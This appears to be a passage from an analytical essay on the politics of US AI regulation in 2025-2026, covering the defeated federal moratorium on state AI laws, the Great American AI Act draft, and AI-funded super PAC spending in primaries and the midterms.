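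### The federal moratorium

In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer reports that supporters had put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republicans' main budget bill, so quietly that the House passed the bill before most opponents noticed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the moratorium was in it.

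Senators, populists and unions led the fight to remove the provision. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also wrote to the leaders of Congress for herself and 16 other governors. They praised Trump's bill but refused to give up their states' power to protect their citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that lobbies for AI safeguards, also opposed the provision.

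The fight was closer than the final vote of 99 to 1 suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and could pass a budget bill without any Democrats. Even if all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to remove the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republicans, and they had three in Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise fell apart after Steve Bannon and others protested angrily to her office, and Blackburn then co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. By about one in the morning it was clear the moratorium lacked the votes, and almost everyone, including Cruz, voted for the amendment.

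The hardest vote to win was thus that of a conservative Republican, and the best-known person who pressed her was a populist broadcaster. An AI safety group's donors could hardly have deterred her, because she was not dealing mainly with AI safety groups. Nobody in Transformer's account of the fight objects to effective altruism or declines to take part because of it.

This also suggests the main rival explanation for the victory, that the alliance did not need AI safety advocates to win. Governors defend state powers whatever the subject, and parents' groups wanted to keep laws that protect children from chatbots. Advocates contributed staff and arguments, but they probably did not supply the deciding votes.

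### The Great American AI Act

In 2026 supporters of preemption offered federal regulation in return. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, presented the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It would have overridden many state laws on AI development. In exchange, it proposed a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) that would have been easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests such models.

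ARI opposed the draft so strongly that it ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

In public, the safety groups that rejected the draft argued that any deal with preemption was unacceptable and that this one showed how far the industry had captured the process. Leicht infers two tactical reasons as well. The groups expect better offers as states pass more laws and voters care more about AI, so they want to defeat a premature deal quickly. They are also committed to the allies who helped them defeat the moratorium, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models.

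ARI's Chris MacKenzie was similarly optimistic in 2025, when he told Transformer that AI had energised members of both parties and that Congress could pass meaningful safeguards. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept preemption in exchange for safeguards. Leicht says he liked the draft, which is a reason to treat his account of ARI's motives with some care.

Leicht argues more broadly that a coalition built to block legislation can't easily switch to writing it. The partners' interests in this case support his claim. An AI safety group would have exchanged state rules on frontier models for stronger federal ones. A child safety group or a union would have gained nothing it had campaigned for and might have lost state laws it relied on. The potential loss depended on how broadly courts would read a ban on state rules for AI "development", but even a small risk isn't worth taking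 for a group that gets nothing in return. These groups would have had the same reason to refuse the exchange even if effective altruists had never funded AI safety groups.

The coalition may have refused because it expected a better offer, so the refusal doesn't show that it is unable to bargain. A fairer test would be a bill that offered every partner something, such as one that combined frontier rules with protections for children and left state labour laws alone. If the coalition turned that down too, Leicht would have a much stronger case. SB 53 is a partial counterexample, since some of the groups that had sponsored SB 1047 settled for less the following year. But they were working in a state that Democrats control, and none of their allies had to give up an existing law.

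The advertisements may have done more lasting damage than the refusal. Leicht thinks the bill was probably never going to pass, and he worries more about the effect on legislators who care about safety and are willing to make difficult trades, because they have watched a safety group attack a colleague for proposing one. He would like to see several AI safety organisations with different politics, so that a legislator who disagrees with one can work with another. Some of these organisations would campaign against each other, a drawback he accepts.

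### Two primaries

Effective altruists tried to elect one of their own to Congress in 2022. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried funded, spent more than $10 million supporting him, an unusually large sum for a House primary. House Majority PAC, which supports Democrats in House races, added about $1 million.

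The money soon overshadowed Flynn's message. His rivals jointly protested House Majority PAC's involvement, and critics called him a cryptocurrency billionaire's candidate. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with union support, won with about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18%. Voters were reacting to a rich outsider's money rather than to his fraud, since FTX did not collapse until six months later.

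Flynn's opponents publicised his tie to Bankman-Fried, but it is less clear that the tie defeated him. Flynn had never held office and had spent years away from Oregon, while Salinas had a record in office and local allies. Without the advertisements Bankman-Fried funded, Flynn might not have come second. The money probably lost him some votes and won him others, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

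Alex Bores was a much stronger candidate. He was a member of New York's state assembly with a master's degree in computer science, and he had written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. The group was formed partly because the moratorium had been defeated. Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Meta and others had pledged $200 million to two such groups in August 2025, less than two months after the vote.

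In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores says that Leading the Future promised to spend at least $10 million against him. Adam Billen of Encode, quoted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), thought the group mainly wanted to show other politicians how regulating AI could hurt them.

Published spending totals for the race differ, partly because they count different organisations. Fortune (2026) includes every super PAC on the side of regulation. NDTV Profit and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, give only what Public First spent for Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses federal election records to add up what the two main networks spent on either side.

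| Source | For Bores, $ million | Against Bores, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| NDTV Profit | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Stan | about 15 | more than 8.1 | about 23 |
| Sledge | – | – | 21.3 |

Sledge's total does not separate the two sides, but in the other three counts Bores's supporters far outspent his opponents. Micah Lasher, another assembly member and a former aide to the district's retiring congressman, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores finished second.

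Opponents cited the ties here. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors and "the Effective Altruist community", according to The Verge Today (2026). The charge had some basis, because effective altruists encouraged one another to support him and an Anthropic-funded network spent millions. But Bores had passed his law before most of that money arrived, so the donors more likely chose him for his views than gave him those views.

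Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, also rejected the idea that his group belonged to Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before the company gave it $20 million. He described the contest as one between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters. Anthropic later doubled its contribution to $40 million. Sledge reports that the company gave to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that its money not be spent on elections, though this leaves other donations free for campaigns.

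Lasher treated both sides' money as a reason for distrust. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. But he had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Public First's candidate lost, the seat still went to someone who wants regulation. This was a much better result for AI safety advocates than the headlines suggested.

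The simplest rival explanation for Bores's defeat is that Lasher was the favourite from the start. Voters who cared about AI could also support Lasher without giving up much. Anthropic's money may have lost Bores some votes, as Bankman-Fried's may have lost Flynn some. But Bores also faced $8 million of hostile spending, which Flynn did not, so comparing the two races cannot isolate the effect of a donor's reputation.

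### What the advertisements said

In its advertisements to voters, Leading the Future attacked Bores over a different tie, his former job at Palantir, a company whose software helps the immigration agency ICE. The group accused him of building and selling technology for deportations. NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* reports that Bores said he had left Palantir in 2019 over its work with ICE, and that his campaign sent a letter demanding an end to the advertisements, which it called false and defamatory. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the super PAC's backers.

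Vlasto said that immigration would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was most effective. When speaking to a reporter, he had accused Bores of belonging to effective altruists, but he evidently expected deportations to sway more Manhattan Democrats. This is evidence of how well the label works in one unusually liberal district, and Republican primary voters might respond to it quite differently.

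Elsewhere, both networks mostly advertised on issues other than AI. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one ad that praised a Utah Republican's standing with Trump and another about an Oregon Democrat's fights for local jobs and against drug companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs with names like Defending Our Values PAC ran ads in Texas that never mentioned the technology. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) contrasts a video saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" with one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

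None of the advertisements described above uses the effective altruism label, so voters who saw only those would have learned nothing about the field's ties. AI super PACs paid for hundreds of advertisements, however, and some mailer or online video may have named effective altruism or Anthropic. In his statement, Vlasto told groups and endorsers that they were foolish to think they were taking on billionaires by backing Bores, an argument aimed more at progressive organisations than at the public.

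Colin McGlynn, who advises the progressive group Demand Progress Action on AI policy, knew who was funding the pro-regulation super PACs and disliked the arrangement, but did not hold it against the cause. He told The New Republic in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that he would rather no AI super PACs existed, but that as long as they do, he prefers to have some money on the side of regulation.

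### The November midterms

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these figures, so the group could finish with as many as 43 wins.

The two sums total $117 million, far more than the $79 million that White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, traced to AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The figures differ mostly because White counted only reported spending for or against candidates for Congress. That excludes, for example, the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. A network can also have costs that are not reported as spending on a candidate.

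Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First (at least 85% against 59%), but a group can raise its win rate by funding candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

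Leading the Future followed a similar plan. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If, for example, 34 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had safe seats and all 34 won, the other 14 would have won 7 races, or half, a lower rate than Public First's overall. Comparing the two networks' results requires the true number of safe seats, which may be different.

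Most of the money that could have changed a result went into primaries, on which the two networks spent $50.7 million. In Montana, a super PAC that Brockman helps to fund spent $877,000 on advertisements for a Republican whose opponent lost by 30 points, a margin so large that the advertisements may not have been necessary. Public First's spending is more likely to have made a difference in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who narrowly won her primary. Her main opponent, Nida Allam, was a progressive. If the money saved Foushee, it also helped defeat the kind of candidate whose supporters AI safety advocates want in a broad coalition.

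### The Democratic wave and data centres

Democrats did so well in November that it is hard to tell how much their candidates' positions on AI mattered. According to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*, a reprint from the left-wing site Daily Kos, they won at least 260 House seats and Republicans lost nine seats in the Senate. About 64% of the AI super PACs' money in congressional races helped Democrats, so the party's good year was bound to improve the results of whichever network had backed more Democrats.

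Comparing Republicans with one another helps separate the two effects. If voters had been punishing candidates for their ties to the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan cites a Fortune count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives the example of Rhett Marques in Alabama. Public First spent $960,000 to help him win his primary, but he then lost in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party. The number of races is small, but party seems to have mattered far more than which AI network supported a candidate.

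Both networks can claim some credit for the result in Colorado's 8th district, but the seat was one of the closest in the country in 2024 and probably would have changed hands in a year like this without any AI money. Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans there after Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who wants AI regulation, had funded another super PAC that put $977,000 behind Rutinel in the primary. Public First also helped Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, win a House seat, but his San Francisco district is safely Democratic.

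Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where its allies spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews evidently thought a link to the industry would hurt Graham, and in this case a campaign did put a tie in front of voters, but the tie was to data centres, which many people could see from their homes or notice in their bills.

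In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler credit anger about data centres with helping Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere. Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and two-thirds of respondents to an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The anger was real, but Democrats also won in places where AI was not a prominent issue. To estimate the effect of this anger on the vote, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without planned data centres, after allowing for the national swing.

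Counting winners also assumes that they will vote as their donors would like. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, but he still came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, said that he wanted federal guardrails and that AI could "destroy our kids".

### What the campaign cost the donors

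The clearest cases of people withdrawing support in this election concern Leading the Future. Its part in defeating Bores angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman backed out of giving it a further $25 million. The employees objected to what the super PAC had done, so this isn't purely a case of guilt by association, but its conduct concerned them because of its link to OpenAI. In October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He started a separate project to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

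Public First's spending also had drawbacks, even if it drove no donors away. Leicht argues that AI money tends to turn a whole race into a fight about AI, and that congressional leaders have begun advising members not to take a position on AI. He thinks a small cluster of funders in the style of effective altruism makes this worse, because opponents can easily identify it and raise money against it. A legislator who stays silent for this reason may want to avoid $8 million of hostile advertisements, rather than object to any group's donors.

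Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now worry more about angering voters over AI than about the industry's spending. If he is right, ARI's decision to wait for a better offer than the Great American AI Act will look sensible, at least in the House.

The Senate is a harder test because AI regulation needs 60 votes there, as Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election. Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, which benefits when bills stall, told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. A loss of nine seats would leave the Republicans with 44, so supporters of a bill would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
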